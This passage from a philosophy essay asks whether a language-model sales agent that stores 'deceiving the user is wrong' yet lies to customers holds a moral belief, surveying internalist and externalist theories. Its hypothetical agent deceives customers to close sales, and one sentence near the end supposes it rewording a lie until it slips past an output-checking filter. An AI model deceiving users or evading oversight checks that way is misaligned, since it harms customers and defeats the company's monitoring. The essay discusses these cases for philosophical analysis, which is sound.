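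Häggström later came close to this point himself. Müller and Cannon had argued that a superintelligence must also be good at ethical reasoning, and would therefore see that its goal was bad. Häggström (2021) replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* with the example of a superintelligent Go player thinking about the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false, and a very intelligent player will realise this. If we instead define the phrase without mentioning the player's goal, for example as more violations of the Ten Commandments, the player might accept the claim and still not care about the violations.

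The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maximiser couldn't broaden its outlook and adopt a better goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips, but something like making paperclips until a worthier goal came along. He treats goals much as internalists treat moral judgments, in that what the system later does determines which state it was in. By the same reasoning, a sales agent that gave up a sale to be honest never had closing sales as its only final goal.

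### Reciting without judging

If a customer asks the unmoved sales agent for its opinion and it answers that deceiving people is wrong, internalists need to explain what it is doing. The best-known explanation comes from R. M. Hare, who pointed out in 1952 that writers can put inverted commas around a moral word to show that they mean somebody else's standards. In Faraci and McPherson's example, a person who dislikes the local customs writes that "justice" around here involves a lot of public beatings. Hare thought that people who aren't moved by their own moral statements use moral words in this way too, even without the inverted commas.

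This reading fits a language model fairly well. The model learned from text that contains a great deal about what people call wrong, so when the agent says that deceiving the user is wrong, it might mean that people call it wrong. That is a belief about people, and probably a true one. A salesman with no scruples could hold the same belief and use it to predict which lies his customers would resent.

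In *Moral judgment purposivism*, Bedke (2008) thinks that Hare's reply becomes desperate when applied to an otherwise virtuous person who lapses once. Suppose the sales agent is inclined to be honest with ninety-nine customers but, because of a glitch, not with the hundredth, though the program retrieved the same sentence each time. It would be strange to say that the sentence expressed a moral judgment ninety-nine times and reported public opinion once. It seems better to say that the judgment was also there the hundredth time but failed to have its usual effect.

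Externalists also have cases of lasting change. Bromwich's *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism* recounts Richard Joyce's version of Eugenie, a character from the Marquis de Sade. Eugenie is well brought up and morally sensitive until a pair of libertines corrupt her. She still calls charity good and licentiousness wicked, but now she is repelled by what she calls good and attracted to what she calls wicked. Joyce sees no reason to think she has stopped understanding the words. A model trained to do the opposite of whatever it reads is right would be a bit like Eugenie, except that it might never have been morally sensitive.

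Bromwich replies that a person can apply a word to the right things without understanding it. In an example she takes from Tyler Burge, a man she calls Albert can pick out sofas as reliably as anyone else. But he believes that they are works of art or religious objects, that most of them would collapse under any real weight, and that the rest of us are deluded about what they are for, so he doesn't understand what a sofa is. Similarly, a sales agent might sort ten thousand conversations into honest and deceptive ones without a mistake, and label all the deceptive ones "wrong", without understanding what "wrong" means.

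But Albert's remarks about sofas quickly show that he doesn't understand the word, whereas a language model will make all the standard remarks about wrongness, including that people shouldn't do what is wrong. Bromwich is aware of the problem, because a human amoralist can also talk sensibly about morality. She answers that internalists can draw on other views to explain why an agent that lacks the expected behaviour also lacks the moral judgment. A non-cognitivist can say that a moral judgment is a motivating attitude, and an anti-Humean cognitivist can say that moral beliefs motivate without a separate desire. For anyone who accepts neither view, though, the story about Albert gives little reason to doubt that a fluent language model understands the moral words it uses.

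Bromwich also answers an argument about the burden of proof. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir imagines Patrick, who could help a persecuted stranger at no apparent risk to himself. He agrees that he is obliged to help but can't be bothered. Svavarsdóttir says that internalists must rule out from the start a reasonable explanation, that Patrick sincerely judges and doesn't care, so they have to justify ruling it out. Bromwich invents a twin sister, Patricia, who agrees that she ought to help and does. Here externalists must rule out the explanation that Patricia's judgment necessarily brought a motive with it. If Bromwich is right, we can't settle the dispute by collecting agents that recite the moral claim and then either lie or tell the truth.

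Milevski, in *The challenge of amoralism*, objects that Hare's reply assumes moral judgments motivate by definition, which externalists deny. He tries to reach the same conclusion from the nature of sincerity. Someone who sincerely asserts a moral claim must assent to it in her own mind. If evidence is good enough for her to assent, he argues, it must either give her some motive to act on the claim or force her to admit that she doesn't really assent. In his example, a friend persuades Michael that it is wrong to eat animal products. If Michael then said that the evidence had honestly convinced him but given him no motivation at all to stop eating them, we would be baffled. Milevski compares this to Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "it's raining, but I don't believe that it is", because Michael seems to treat the same evidence as both sufficient and insufficient.

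Externalists reject the step from assent to motive, so Milevski has to defend it without assuming internalism. He argues that it is immensely difficult to show that someone has no motive at all. People misreport their motives, and psychologists usually measure motivation by how quickly, strongly and persistently people act, which doesn't help if the motive never leads to action. All this is true, but being unable to rule out a hidden motive doesn't give us a reason to think there is one.

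The defence is weaker still for language agents, because a researcher can run the same conversation thousands of times with the moral claim and thousands of times without it, which nobody can do with Michael. If an agent lied in about 40% of runs, ten thousand runs of each kind would probably be enough to detect a difference of two percentage points.

Milevski's account rules out agents that aren't conscious as well as unmoved ones, because he takes mental assent to be always conscious, and typically the result of conscious deliberation. If the sales agent isn't conscious, it can't assent to anything, and its moral assertions would be insincere even if it never told a lie. An internalist who wants motivation to decide whether an agent has moral beliefs would need a less demanding notion of assent. Perhaps an agent could assent to a claim just by treating it as settled whenever it plans.

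### Judgments as plans

Non-cognitivists have the simplest explanation of why the unmoved agent makes no moral judgment. They think a moral judgment is something like a desire, so an entry such as "You desire that customers know the truth" would be more likely to express one than a declarative sentence. But a desire alone doesn't seem to be enough for a moral judgment. A company could want its customers to know the truth only because it had calculated that returned products cost more than lost sales.

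Allan Gibbard proposed in 2003 that thinking about what one ought to do is thinking about what to do, so concluding that one ought to do something amounts to planning to do it. Faraci and McPherson describe him as claiming that someone who genuinely judges that she ought to do something, and is "of one mind" about it, will try to do it. They note that this can seem implausibly strong because it leaves no room for weakness of will.

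Language agents have many plans, as the characters in Smallville did. Suppose the sales agent's file contains "Tell the customer that the product does not work with her system." This is much closer to a judgment in Gibbard's sense than "deceiving the user is wrong". But to be a plan, and not just be labeled one, the entry has to control what the agent does when the time comes and lead it to drop conflicting plans. If the model writes its reply as though the entry weren't there, the entry is just a false prediction about what the agent will do.

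To have a view about deception in general, the agent would need a general plan, such as telling customers the truth however much the sale is worth, and not just a plan for one customer. Faraci and McPherson mention Michael Ridge's point that general plans usually motivate but don't have to do so every time. Someone can plan to exercise every morning and feel no inclination to do it today. A non-cognitivist who thinks of moral judgments as general plans can therefore accept that an agent judges deception wrong and is occasionally unmoved. According to the survey *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, some non-cognitivists take a similar view of dispositions to act, which they think produce motivation on a particular occasion only when the agent is functioning normally psychologically.

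Being "of one mind" is harder to apply. The agent may have a general plan to be honest in one memory entry and an instruction to close the sale in another, and the model works out each reply afresh. If the agent then plans to tell the customer, falsely, that the product is compatible, and does so, Gibbard could say either that it was in two minds or that it had concluded it ought to lie, whatever its memory contained. We can make sense of this using Faraci and McPherson's distinction between the "ought" that settles what to do and the moral "ought". An agent could regard a lie as morally wrong and still conclude that lying is the thing to do. But then a plan to lie or not to lie can't be the whole of its *moral* judgment. The non-cognitivist would have to add something, perhaps a tendency to blame people who deceive others or to feel guilty about deceiving them, and it isn't obvious what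 in a language agent could play that role.

### Rational agents

Many internalists accept a weaker link between moral judgment and motivation, on which someone can make a moral judgment without being motivated by it. Michael Smith holds that someone who judges it right to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. This lets him treat depression and amoralism differently. As Bromwich explains his view, a depressed person can make a sincere moral judgment even if depression takes away her motivation, whereas an amoralist tries to make moral judgments and fails.

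The unmoved sales agent seems closer to the amoralist than to the depressed person. Faraci and McPherson observe that a depressed person's lack of motivation is general, so he also struggles to do things he thinks would make him feel better. The sales agent is unmoved only by the sentence about deception. It still finds out the customer's budget, drafts the quote and follows it up two days later.

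The model might still be irrational in some other way, so the rationality condition in Smith's claim needs a definition. Milevski complains that the usual list of causes of practical irrationality (rage, grief, distraction, depression, illness) is open-ended. If we count anything that breaks the link between judgment and motive as irrationality, Smith's claim becomes empty. Most of the list doesn't apply to a language agent anyway. Faraci and McPherson's notion of structural rationality, which concerns whether someone's attitudes cohere, is more useful. We could check whether the model notices a conflict when its prompt contains both the moral claim and a plan to lie, and whether it contradicts itself across conversations.

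Goldstein and Levinstein's worry about instability suggests that some agents would do badly on these checks. If so, Smith's condition has the odd consequence that an incoherent agent could believe that deception is wrong without ever being moved by the belief, while a coherent agent with the same record of lying could not believe it. An engineer who made the incoherent agent more consistent, but no more honest, might remove its moral beliefs. Perhaps Smith could accept this, since a coherent liar does seem to have made up its mind more than an incoherent one has.

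### Normal agents

In James Dreier's 1990 version of internalism, anyone who believes something is good will, in a normal context, be at least somewhat motivated to promote it. Faraci and McPherson explain this sense of "normal", which differs from "usual", with the example of a depressed person who learned moral words and responded to them in the ordinary way before he fell ill. When his moral judgments no longer motivate him, we understand this as a departure from that pattern.

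Choosing a standard of normality for a language agent is difficult. If the standard is human psychology, no language agent meets it, and Dreier's principle has no consequences for any of them. The standard could instead be other agents that run on the same model. Suppose the developer trained the model to avoid deception, and nearly every agent that runs on it is reluctant to lie. The sales company then retrains its own copy to sell more aggressively, which removes the reluctance. Its agent would be abnormal by this standard, so it could keep its moral belief without the motivation, as the depressed person does.

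A third possibility is that the agent's own history determines what is normal for it. Bedke notices that Dreier sometimes writes as though behaviour that comes from a lifelong character trait is normal for that person. An agent that had lied from its first day would then be behaving normally, and its lack of motivation would count against its having a moral belief. So the verdict on the retrained agent could depend on whether we treated the retraining as a change to an existing agent or as the start of a new one.

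Faraci and McPherson also describe an outsider who grows up without moral concepts and later joins a society that has them. He learns to follow conversations about what people "ought" to do, but is never motivated to do what he says he ought to. Arguably, he uses the word only in Hare's inverted commas sense, because he has never had the normal connection between judging and being moved. A language model also learned its moral words from people's conversations. But developers usually then train it to behave in particular ways, which may or may not create that connection, so we can't tell whether the model has it just from knowing where it learned the words.

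### A community that cares

Other internalists apply the condition to communities. They hold that a community makes moral judgments only if those judgments generally motivate its members, or did so in the past. An individual member could then make moral judgments even if they never motivated her.

Bedke supports this with the example of Amoralsville, where a dictator punishes roughly the things that we consider wrong. The residents keep their contracts and help people in need, but only out of fear and self-interest. They have no moral words until they pick up our radio broadcasts and learn to use "right" and "wrong" correctly. Talking about their obligations becomes a fad, but it never motivates any of them. Bedke thinks that they are not making moral judgments, though a single person in our own society who lacked moral motivation could be. By contrast, he thinks the people of planet Alpha,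 an example from Joshua Gert and Alfred Mele, may still be making moral judgments because of their history. They evolved to want to do whatever they morally ought to, but a catastrophe then left them all too listless to care.

Language models learned moral vocabulary much as Amoralsville did, from a great deal of other people's talk. But Amoralsville only listens to us, while the sales agent talks to customers who rely on its answers and can object if it misleads them. Faraci and McPherson suggest that we may count someone as a moral judge because we have a reasonable chance of influencing her through moral discussion. If a customer could make the agent more careful by telling it "it would be wrong to mislead me", she would have some reason to treat it as a member of her moral community.

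The unmoved agent would ignore her, but a community can contain a few members like that. So if the agent belongs to our community, it could have a moral belief that never moves it. But if ten thousand copies of the agent traded only with one another, and none had ever been moved, they would be more like Amoralsville, and the same sentence in the same file would not be a moral belief.

That is hard to accept, as a case from Faraci and McPherson illustrates. Everyone in Anethicalia talks about what they "ought" to do, but this talk motivates no one except Sally, who plans her life around what she thinks she ought to do. It seems wrong to deny that she makes ethical judgments just because her neighbours are unmoved.

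Faraci and McPherson also doubt how much we can learn from imaginary communities like these. People who didn't care about cooperation or each other's welfare would have had no reason to develop words for keeping track of such things, so it is hard to know what we are supposed to imagine. Language models largely remove this difficulty, because we know they use moral words because the text they learned from is full of them. Somebody could build a population of fluent speakers who don't care about these things, even if one would never have evolved.

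### What the claim is for

On Bedke's own theory, one purpose of a moral judgment is to motivate people, and a state without this purpose is not a moral judgment. He takes his notion of purpose from Ruth Millikan. The purpose of a heart is to pump blood because pumping blood helped earlier hearts, and the genes for them, to spread. A diseased heart that can't pump is still a heart, while a water pump isn't one even if it can pump blood. Bedke argues that moral judgments similarly became established because they got people to cooperate. An amoralist's judgment is therefore a real moral judgment that fails to serve its purpose, like the diseased heart.

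Bedke imagines a community that pops into existence in a swamp, whose members talk and behave much as we do. Their states did not evolve and nobody designed them, so the states have no purposes, and Bedke is reluctant to count them as moral judgments. Humans do design language agents, so a moral claim stored in one could have a purpose.

The purpose of a stored sentence would depend on how it got there. If the company wrote "deceiving the user is wrong" to stop its agent misleading people, the sentence is there to influence conduct. If the program saved the same sentence while summarising a customer's angry email, it is there to record what the customer thinks. Training complicates this. Pretraining adjusts a model to predict text, so whatever a newly pretrained model uses to tell right from wrong is there because it helped with prediction. Later training for honest conduct preserves whatever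 makes the model behave honestly, which is more like the history that Bedke describes.

So if the company wrote the sentence and it has never had any effect, Bedke could call it a defective moral judgment. He doesn't have to, though, because he claims only that the purpose of influencing conduct is necessary for a moral judgment, not that it is sufficient. A notice in an office kitchen saying that it is wrong to take other people's milk also has that purpose, and nobody thinks the notice has made a moral judgment.

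### Never, sometimes and always moved

These versions of internalism differ most over agents that the moral claim never moves. In the table, the claim "moves" an agent if it inclines the agent at all against deception, even if the agent then lies. An entry that allows a moral belief means only that the given version of internalism doesn't rule one out.

| Version | Never moved | Sometimes moved | Always moved |
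|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | No moral belief | Moral belief only on the occasions when the claim moves it | Moral belief allowed |
| Non-cognitivist, with general plans | No moral judgment | Moral judgment allowed if the plan usually guides what it does | Moral judgment allowed, but as a plan or attitude and not a belief |
| Practical rationality | Moral belief allowed only if the agent is irrational | Moral belief allowed if the lapses are irrational | Moral belief allowed |
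| Normality | Moral belief allowed only if the agent is abnormal for its kind | Moral belief allowed if the lapses are abnormal | Moral belief allowed |
| Community | Moral belief allowed if moral judgments generally move its community, or once did | Same as for never moved | Same as for never moved, which is awkward for someone like Sally |
| Function | Defective moral belief allowed if the claim's purpose is to motivate | Moral belief allowed on the same condition, defective when it fails to motivate | Moral belief allowed on the same condition |

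If the claim motivates an agent only some of the time, the first row awkwardly implies that the agent gains and loses a moral belief from one customer to the next while its memory stays the same. An unconditional internalist could reply that the motivation can be dispositional, but this doesn't help with an agent that reads the claim and is not motivated.

An agent might always be moved by the claim that deception is wrong and still have no moral belief. Internalists hold that moral judgments must motivate, but something other than a moral judgment could have the same effect. Suppose the sales company adds a simple filter that blocks any message containing the word "compatible" when the product isn't. The filter would stop this lie every time without having any beliefs about lying. To show that an agent moved every time has a moral belief, we would still have to show that it has beliefs at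 all, and that it believes deception is wrong.

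## The externalist case for a separate link from judgment to action

Externalists can say that the unmoved sales agent believes deceiving the user is wrong and doesn't care. They don't need inverted commas or a theory of sincerity to describe it this way, and they would say the same of a person who agreed that lying was wrong and went on lying without a qualm.

Faraci and McPherson say externalists must argue against a necessary link between moral judgment and motivation, and also explain why the two so often go together. For the first task, externalists rely mostly on the amoralist, someone who makes moral judgments but isn't motivated by them. Michael Smith thinks they can do the second only by making good people out to be rather strange. Anyone who builds a language agent faces a practical version of the second task, because if motivation doesn't come with the judgment, something else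 has to supply it.

### Brink's amoralist and Svavarsdóttir's Patrick

In 1989 David Brink defined the amoralist as "someone who recognises the existence of moral considerations and remains unmoved". *Making Moral Judgements* (Millar, 2005) sets out his argument against internalism. Internalists think it is a conceptual truth that moral judgments motivate, so for them an amoralist is as impossible as a married bachelor. But amoralists seem possible, and Brink thinks a few exist, including certain sociopaths. Their rarity doesn't matter, because a single possible case would refute unconditional internalism.

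According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Russ Shafer-Landau argues that amoralists must be conceptually possible because we can imagine them. But people can also seem to imagine a largest prime number, which is impossible, and internalists will say that we are only imagining someone who talks like a moral judge. Externalists also have cases where the person isn't cold or cynical. She might judge it right to do something but believe that she would fail, or that she would have to give up something she dearly wants. It seems plausible that she could make the judgment and feel no inclination to act. Similarly, the sales agent might judge that it ought to warn every customer whom an earlier agent misled, but have no way of reaching them. If it made no plan to warn them, we wouldn't conclude that it had never made the judgment.

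Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's version of the amoralist is Patrick, who agrees that he ought to help a persecuted stranger but can't be bothered. Johnson (2001) fills in the story from her 1999 article. Patrick is responding to Virginia, who appeals to explicit moral considerations in asking him to help victims of political oppression. We are to suppose that Patrick is honest, strong-willed and competent with moral concepts, so he isn't pretending to agree, and he isn't too weak to do what he wants.

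As Wallace (2001) explains, Svavarsdóttir asks us to treat Patrick's behaviour as something to investigate empirically. An internalist could suggest that Patrick has a moral motive too weak ever to show. Svavarsdóttir finds it more plausible that he has no such motive, but her argument requires only that internalists bear the burden of proof for ruling this out. They could try to meet it by showing that their thesis follows from the best account of moral concepts. But then they couldn't also use the thesis to choose that account, as non-cognitivists often have. This point survives the reply about Patrick's obliging twin, Patricia, because even if both sides carry a burden of proof, neither may assume its own conclusion.

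Johnson considers the case from Virginia's side. Virginia can see that Patrick has no desire to be moral, yet a reasonable person in her position would go on telling him about the cruelty and the injustice. Johnson thinks this makes sense only if Virginia takes moral considerations to have motivating power of their own, since otherwise arguing with him would be pointless. Svavarsdóttir (2001) replied that many of us give up on people like Patrick, and that those who persist may be hoping he will connect emotionally with what they describe. This reply seems sufficient. An account of how prisoners live might move Patrick to pity, which isn't a desire to be moral. A customer who tells the sales agent that the wrong software would ruin her business may likewise influence it through an instruction to protect customers' interests, even if "it would be wrong to mislead me" had no effect.

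Wallace agrees that Patrick defeats internalism as a conceptual requirement on moral judgment, but he points out that the case can be filled in two ways. Patrick might accept that his obligation counts strongly in favour of helping and still be unmoved, perhaps because he is depressed, in which case he is irrational. Or he might accept that he is obliged to help but deny that this gives him any reason to do it, which is how Wallace understands moral cynics. We could ask the sales agent to list the considerations for and against telling the customer that the product is compatible. An agent like the depressed Patrick would list "it would be wrong" as a consideration against, and then lie. An agent like the cynic would leave that consideration out, though if asked it would agree that the lie was wrong.

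The amoralist doesn't establish everything that externalists usually believe. Millar notes that they also hold that a moral judgment can't motivate anyone without a prior and independent desire. Thomas Nagel, on Millar's reading, denies that moral judgments guarantee motivation but thinks that they can motivate without such a desire. Patrick's case is compatible with Nagel's view. Patrick's lack of motivation doesn't show that Virginia's judgment needed a desire to motivate her.

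### Smith's fetishism argument

Smith's counter-argument starts with people who change their minds. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones thinks that abortion is wrong and joins a protest line outside a clinic. Thomson then convinces her that it is permissible. We would expect Jones to stop protesting, unless she is depressed, apathetic or weak-willed. Internalists can easily explain this, because on their view the new judgment brings its own motivation and the old motivation disappears with the old judgment. Externalists have to explain why Jones's motivation changes when her judgment does by appealing to something outside the judgment.

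Brink proposed sympathy as the link between judgment and action. Many moral demands concern other people, and if sympathy is deep and widespread in human psychology, most people will have some desire to do what they believe they ought to do. Millar objects that sympathy doesn't follow judgment closely enough. He imagines John, who thinks it is wrong to hold asylum seekers in detention centres and breaks the law to help them out of concern for their well-being. Over long conversations, a friend in the government persuades John that detention is right. The friend's arguments are abstract and don't appeal to John's sympathy, which remains as strong as before. We would still expect John to become motivated to stop helping the detainees, and sympathy can't explain why.

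Adding more ordinary desires doesn't obviously help. Shafer-Landau suggests that self-concern covers some obligations, while kindness and a wish to avoid harm cover others. Millar replies with an example about library books. A man returns his books on time because he doesn't want to pay a fine. If the library exempts him from fines by mistake, he may keep returning them on time because he doesn't want to deprive other readers. But he would still do so if he decided he had no obligation to return them. His conduct follows his desires and matches his moral judgment only by coincidence.

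What would follow the judgment is a desire that has rightness in its content. With a *de dicto* moral desire, a person wants to do whatever is right, as such. With a *de re* moral desire, she wants a particular thing that is in fact right, such as that the user not be misled, and the idea of rightness need not come into it. Smith thinks that externalists have to rely on the de dicto desire, and that this is fatal to their view:

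1. When a good and strong-willed person changes her moral judgment, her motivation reliably changes with it.
2. Internalists can explain this by the judgment alone.
3. Externalists need a motive outside the judgment, and only a de dicto moral desire would follow the judgment wherever it went.
4. So, on the externalist account, a good person cares about honesty, or about her friends, only because she wants to do right and believes that this is right.
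5. But good people care about honesty and their friends directly. To care in this way only about doing right is "a fetish or moral vice".
6. So externalists misdescribe good people, and internalism gives the better explanation.

Smith's own internalism is the weaker kind, which makes an exception for practical irrationality, but he thinks the argument supports both kinds. His complaint resembles Bernard Williams's remark that a man who can save either his wife or a stranger has "one thought too many" if he saves his wife after reflecting that it is permissible in such situations. A customer might feel the same about a sales agent that told her the truth only because its file said truthfulness was right. She might prefer one that didn't want her to be misled.

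### Explaining changes of mind without the desire to do right

Several replies dispute the claim that only a de dicto desire would follow the judgment. Strandberg (2007), in *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation*, describes a woman who thinks it right not to give money to the beggars in the town centre because she assumes they would spend it on drugs. She believes that helping people in need makes actions right, and she also wants to help them. When she learns that the beggars wouldn't buy drugs, she comes to think that giving would help them. This new belief changes her judgment, and it changes her motivation by connecting giving with her existing desire to help people in need, which is de re and is the only desire in the explanation.

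Cases in which someone changes her view of what makes actions right are harder to explain. Suppose the woman used to think that what mattered was making people better able to look after themselves, but now thinks it is helping them when they are in need. A desire to promote self-reliance won't explain why she now wants to give. Strandberg suggests that she may have wanted to help people in need all along, and that her new moral view led her to act on this desire. Similarly, an egoist who converts to altruism and begins to act on it probably already had some unselfish inclinations. Strandberg admits that we can't always assume such a prior desire. If John had none that his friend's arguments about detention could engage, an externalist would have to appeal to the de dicto desire to explain why he changed sides.

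Faraci and McPherson defend the appeal to ordinary motives that Millar rejects. Good people usually have several such motives, including prudence, kindness, respect, concern for particular people and a wish to be able to justify what they do. Together these could produce a strong correlation between moral judgment and motivation that varies from person to person, as the actual correlation seems to. They could also explain cases where the correlation fails. Faraci and McPherson report that vegan philosophers often meet people who say they are convinced they ought to be vegan but aren't motivated to do it. Such people seem sincere, and their other moral judgments normally move them, but it is hard to feel much about distant animals or to sense anything wrong in drinking a glass of milk.

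The vegan case is also awkward for Smith's premise that motivation reliably follows judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Copp doubted that motivation follows judgment as regularly as philosophers assume. Smith can answer that he means only good and strong-willed people, but Strandberg thinks this phrase covers two kinds of person. One kind reliably recognises what makes actions right. She may be wrong about particular facts, but she doesn't change her mind about what matters morally, which is the hard case. The other kind does whatever she judges right, whether or not her judgment is good. Smith later made clear that he meant this kind, and called her a "moralist". Her motivation would always follow her judgment, but it is no longer obvious that wanting above all to do what is right would be out of character for her.

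Copp and James Dreier both proposed links that lead to direct concern. Copp suggested that a good person might simply be disposed to desire whatever she believes it right to do. When she changes her mind, she acquires a new desire for the thing itself, not derived from a more basic desire to do right. In Dreier's model, the good person has a second-order desire, a desire about her own desires. She wants to care about whatever is right. If she comes to believe that she has been neglecting her neighbours, this leads her to start caring about them. Similarly, someone who wants to like opera may go to enough performances that she ends up loving it, and her love then no longer depends on her wish to have it.

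We could build either mechanism into the sales agent. For Copp's, we would have to train the model to adopt a matching goal whenever it formed a moral judgment. For Dreier's, the company could write an instruction such as "whenever you conclude that something is wrong, make avoiding it one of your own goals". After concluding that deception was wrong, the agent would store "You desire that users not be misled" and act on it directly. But the more independent this goal is of the judgment, the less closely it will follow a change of mind. Suppose the agent later concluded that it was fine to mislead a user about a surprise party her colleagues were planning. The old goal would still count against misleading her unless the mechanism also revised goals when the judgments behind them changed.

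Dreier's model also faces the objection that it may support Smith's view rather than externalism. Caring about what one thinks worth caring about makes one's desires more coherent, and coherence is arguably part of being rational. If every rational person must therefore have this second-order desire, rational people's moral judgments necessarily motivate them, as Smith believes. An externalist can reply that someone like the cynical Patrick, who sees nothing worth caring about in morality, has coherent desires without the second-order desire.

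### In defence of wanting to do right

Svavarsdóttir accepts the de dicto desire and denies that there is anything wrong with it. On her view, as Wallace presents it, a good person wants to be moral and also cares directly about honesty, fairness and other people's happiness. Someone first moved by the desire to be moral may come to care about these things for their own sake. *Externalism, motivation, and moral knowledge* similarly argues that an externalist can say a virtuous agent also cares directly about justice. It concedes that there might be some other problem with having the de dicto desire at all, though this wouldn't be the problem of having one thought too many.

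A good person also doesn't have to be thinking about her desire to be moral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Svavarsdóttir holds that this desire plays a role when someone goes from judging that she ought to do something to wanting to do it. Strandberg calls it a background desire, and he points out that someone who has it can still attend to features of an action other than its rightness. People believe that actions are right because of these other features. If the woman in the town centre wants to do right, and believes that giving is right because it helps people in need, she will lose the motive once she stops believing that it helps. So she has to pay attention to the beggars' situation, even if her basic motive is to do right.

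Hallvard Lillehammer goes further in *Smith on moral fetishism* (1997). He argues that concern for what is right, as such, is not a fetish, that de re concern isn't always morally preferable, and that externalists can explain why good people are reliably motivated without a basic de dicto motive. The second claim is the most surprising, but cases that fit it are easy to think of. Suppose a woman has to testify against her brother, who has defrauded his employees. If she testifies because she thinks it is right, and hates doing it, we don't think worse of her than of a sister who wants him convicted and is eager to testify.

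Uncertainty gives a further reason for wanting to do right. A man whose friend is dying may not know whether to tell him the full prognosis. He can't just act on a de re desire to do what is right, because he doesn't know which act that is. He plausibly keeps thinking about it because he wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. An opponent could say that his concern for honesty and for his friend's peace of mind is enough to keep him thinking. That may be so when the right answer depends on things he already cares about, but it is less convincing when he suspects that he has overlooked something.

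Smith's charge still influences the debate over moral worth, which concerns when a right action earns its agent moral praise. Kant thought that it does when she acts because the action is right. In *What is moral fetishism?*, Lerm (2024) writes that in recent years philosophers have largely replaced this account with one on which she must be motivated by the features that make the action right, and that the charge of fetishism is a popular argument for the change. Externalists can concede this argument and keep their view, because the motive that deserves the most praise need not be the one that explains why people's conduct follows their judgments. Millar, who isn't an externalist, thinks that Smith's objection threatens to make genuine moral motivation impossible and applies equally to Smith's own account.

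Wallace has a different worry about fetishes. If only a desire connects people to morality, their interest in it might be like an interest in stamps, which they happen to have but could just as well lack. Morality could then turn out to be a collective fetish, something people give an importance it doesn't merit. Svavarsdóttir accepts that her account leaves this open, but says that explaining why people are motivated was never meant to show that they should be. She adds that the desire can be contingent without being optional, because if rational people ought to be motivated by their moral judgments, and this takes a desire to be moral, then they ought to have that desire. I think both can be right, since Wallace is asking whether morality merits its importance and Svavarsdóttir is explaining how it motivates people.

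### A belief about what is right and a desire to do right

*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) describes an artificial agent with the structure that Svavarsdóttir finds in people. Semler imagines philosophers and computer scientists trying to build a robot that is a moral agent, meaning roughly that it can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. They can give it any sophisticated capacity except consciousness. Suppose the robot believes that helping a stranger is morally right, and it desires to do what is morally right. When it then helps the stranger, Semler says, it acts for a moral reason.

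Neither state would be enough alone. With only the belief, the robot would be like Patrick. If it had the desire but no belief about strangers, it would want to do right and still walk past. The desire is de dicto, so Smith would presumably find the robot's character defective if this were the only thing it cared about. But Semler, answering the objection that moral motivation needs feelings, says that a nonconscious agent could also desire that other people be well off. It might even have more desires about others than about itself, since it would feel no benefit from getting what it wanted.

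She also requires more of a moral agent than a matching belief and desire: it has to notice morally relevant features, treat them as reasons, and be able to change its decisions because of them. In one of her examples, Aleks can take a quick path home that would injure a bystander or a slower path that would injure nobody. He has to notice the bystander and count the injury as a reason against the quick path. If there had been no bystander, he should have been free to take the quick path. An agent that always took the slower path, even when no bystander was there, would never hurt anyone on the way home, but it wouldn't be responding to that reason.

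Semler doesn't claim that any existing AI system meets these conditions, and she expects the capacities to be hard to build. Her account is still useful for the sales agent. The belief would be "telling this customer that the product is compatible would be wrong", which the agent could work out from the stored moral claim and its notes. That leaves open where the desire, or whatever plays the same role, would come from.

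### Three ways to supply the link

The company could write a standing goal into the instructions, which the model reads at every step. The goal might be de dicto, such as "You desire to do what is right", or de re, such as "You desire that users not be misled". The two would lead to different actions if the agent's moral judgments went wrong. Suppose a customer's email or a careless summary convinced the agent that it is permissible to deceive large companies because they have lawyers. With only the de dicto goal, the agent would have no objection to deceiving them. An agent with only the de re goal would still tell them the truth, but it would have no motive to stop doing something else it had come to think wrong, such as pressing a confused customer to sign that afternoon. Svavarsdóttir's good person has both kinds of desire, and a careful company would probably include both kinds of goal.

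The effect of a stored moral goal, like that of any stored sentence, depends on the model. The model also reads the task of closing the sale, and it may give the moral goal less weight, or none.

Training could also supply the link. Developers could train a model so that it tends to drop any plan it judges wrong, which would be close to Copp's disposition. Or they could train it just to avoid false statements, whether or not it judges them wrong. Both models would usually tell the customer the truth. They would differ over wrongdoing that involved no false statement, because only the first would tend to stop.

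The company could also leave the agent as it is and install a separate program that compares each outgoing message with the product database and blocks any message claiming a compatibility the product doesn't have. This check would reliably catch the lies it was built to catch, even if the agent had no moral beliefs and no interest in honesty. But the agent would go on planning to lie, and it might reword the claim until it got past the check.

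Of these, the outside check is most clearly not the agent's own motive. It only affects which of the agent's attempts succeed, so if the company removed it, the agent's plans would not change. A motive should affect what the agent tries to do, and should lead it to look for honest ways of making the sale.

It is harder to say when a trained disposition is a motive. John Skorupski, in a comment for the review service BEARS, describes a driver who has been at the wheel so long that he fails to act on his judgment. We wouldn't say that he had lost a desire. So perhaps no special desire is involved when all goes well either, and the disposition to act on one's moral judgments is just how a mind works when nothing interferes. Svavarsdóttir concedes that not every difference in how a judgment motivates comes from a difference in desire, but she thinks we should speak of a desire when the difference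 shows up in a whole pattern of conduct, thought and emotional reaction. She admits that she hasn't worked out which features of the pattern matter, and calls her view a working hypothesis.

Even without the emotional part, her suggestion gives us something to look for in the sales agent. A model trained only to avoid certain phrases might not tend to check the compatibility list, mention a workaround or correct a misunderstanding that the customer had reached on her own. Its training would only have built a filter into the model. If the agent did all these things, even when the customer wrote in French or asked in an unusual way, its disposition would be much more like wanting her not to be misled.

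The same test applies to the written goal. "You desire to do what is right" is the agent's own motive if the model plans around it, and otherwise it is only text. It doesn't matter much that the company wrote the goal, as long as the company doesn't dictate each reply. So a written goal can be a motive only in a suitably trained model, while a trained disposition can be one without any written goal.

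### Measuring the link

An agent's good conduct doesn't show that its moral judgments have anything to do with it. To find out, we have to compare what it does when it judges an act wrong with what it does when it judges an act permissible. Call the difference the reliability of the link:

$$L = P(\text{refrains} \mid \text{judges the act wrong}) - P(\text{refrains} \mid \text{judges the act permissible})$$

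*L* is 1 if the agent always refrains from what it judges wrong and never from what it judges permissible, 0 if it refrains equally often from both, and negative if it refrains more often from what it judges permissible.

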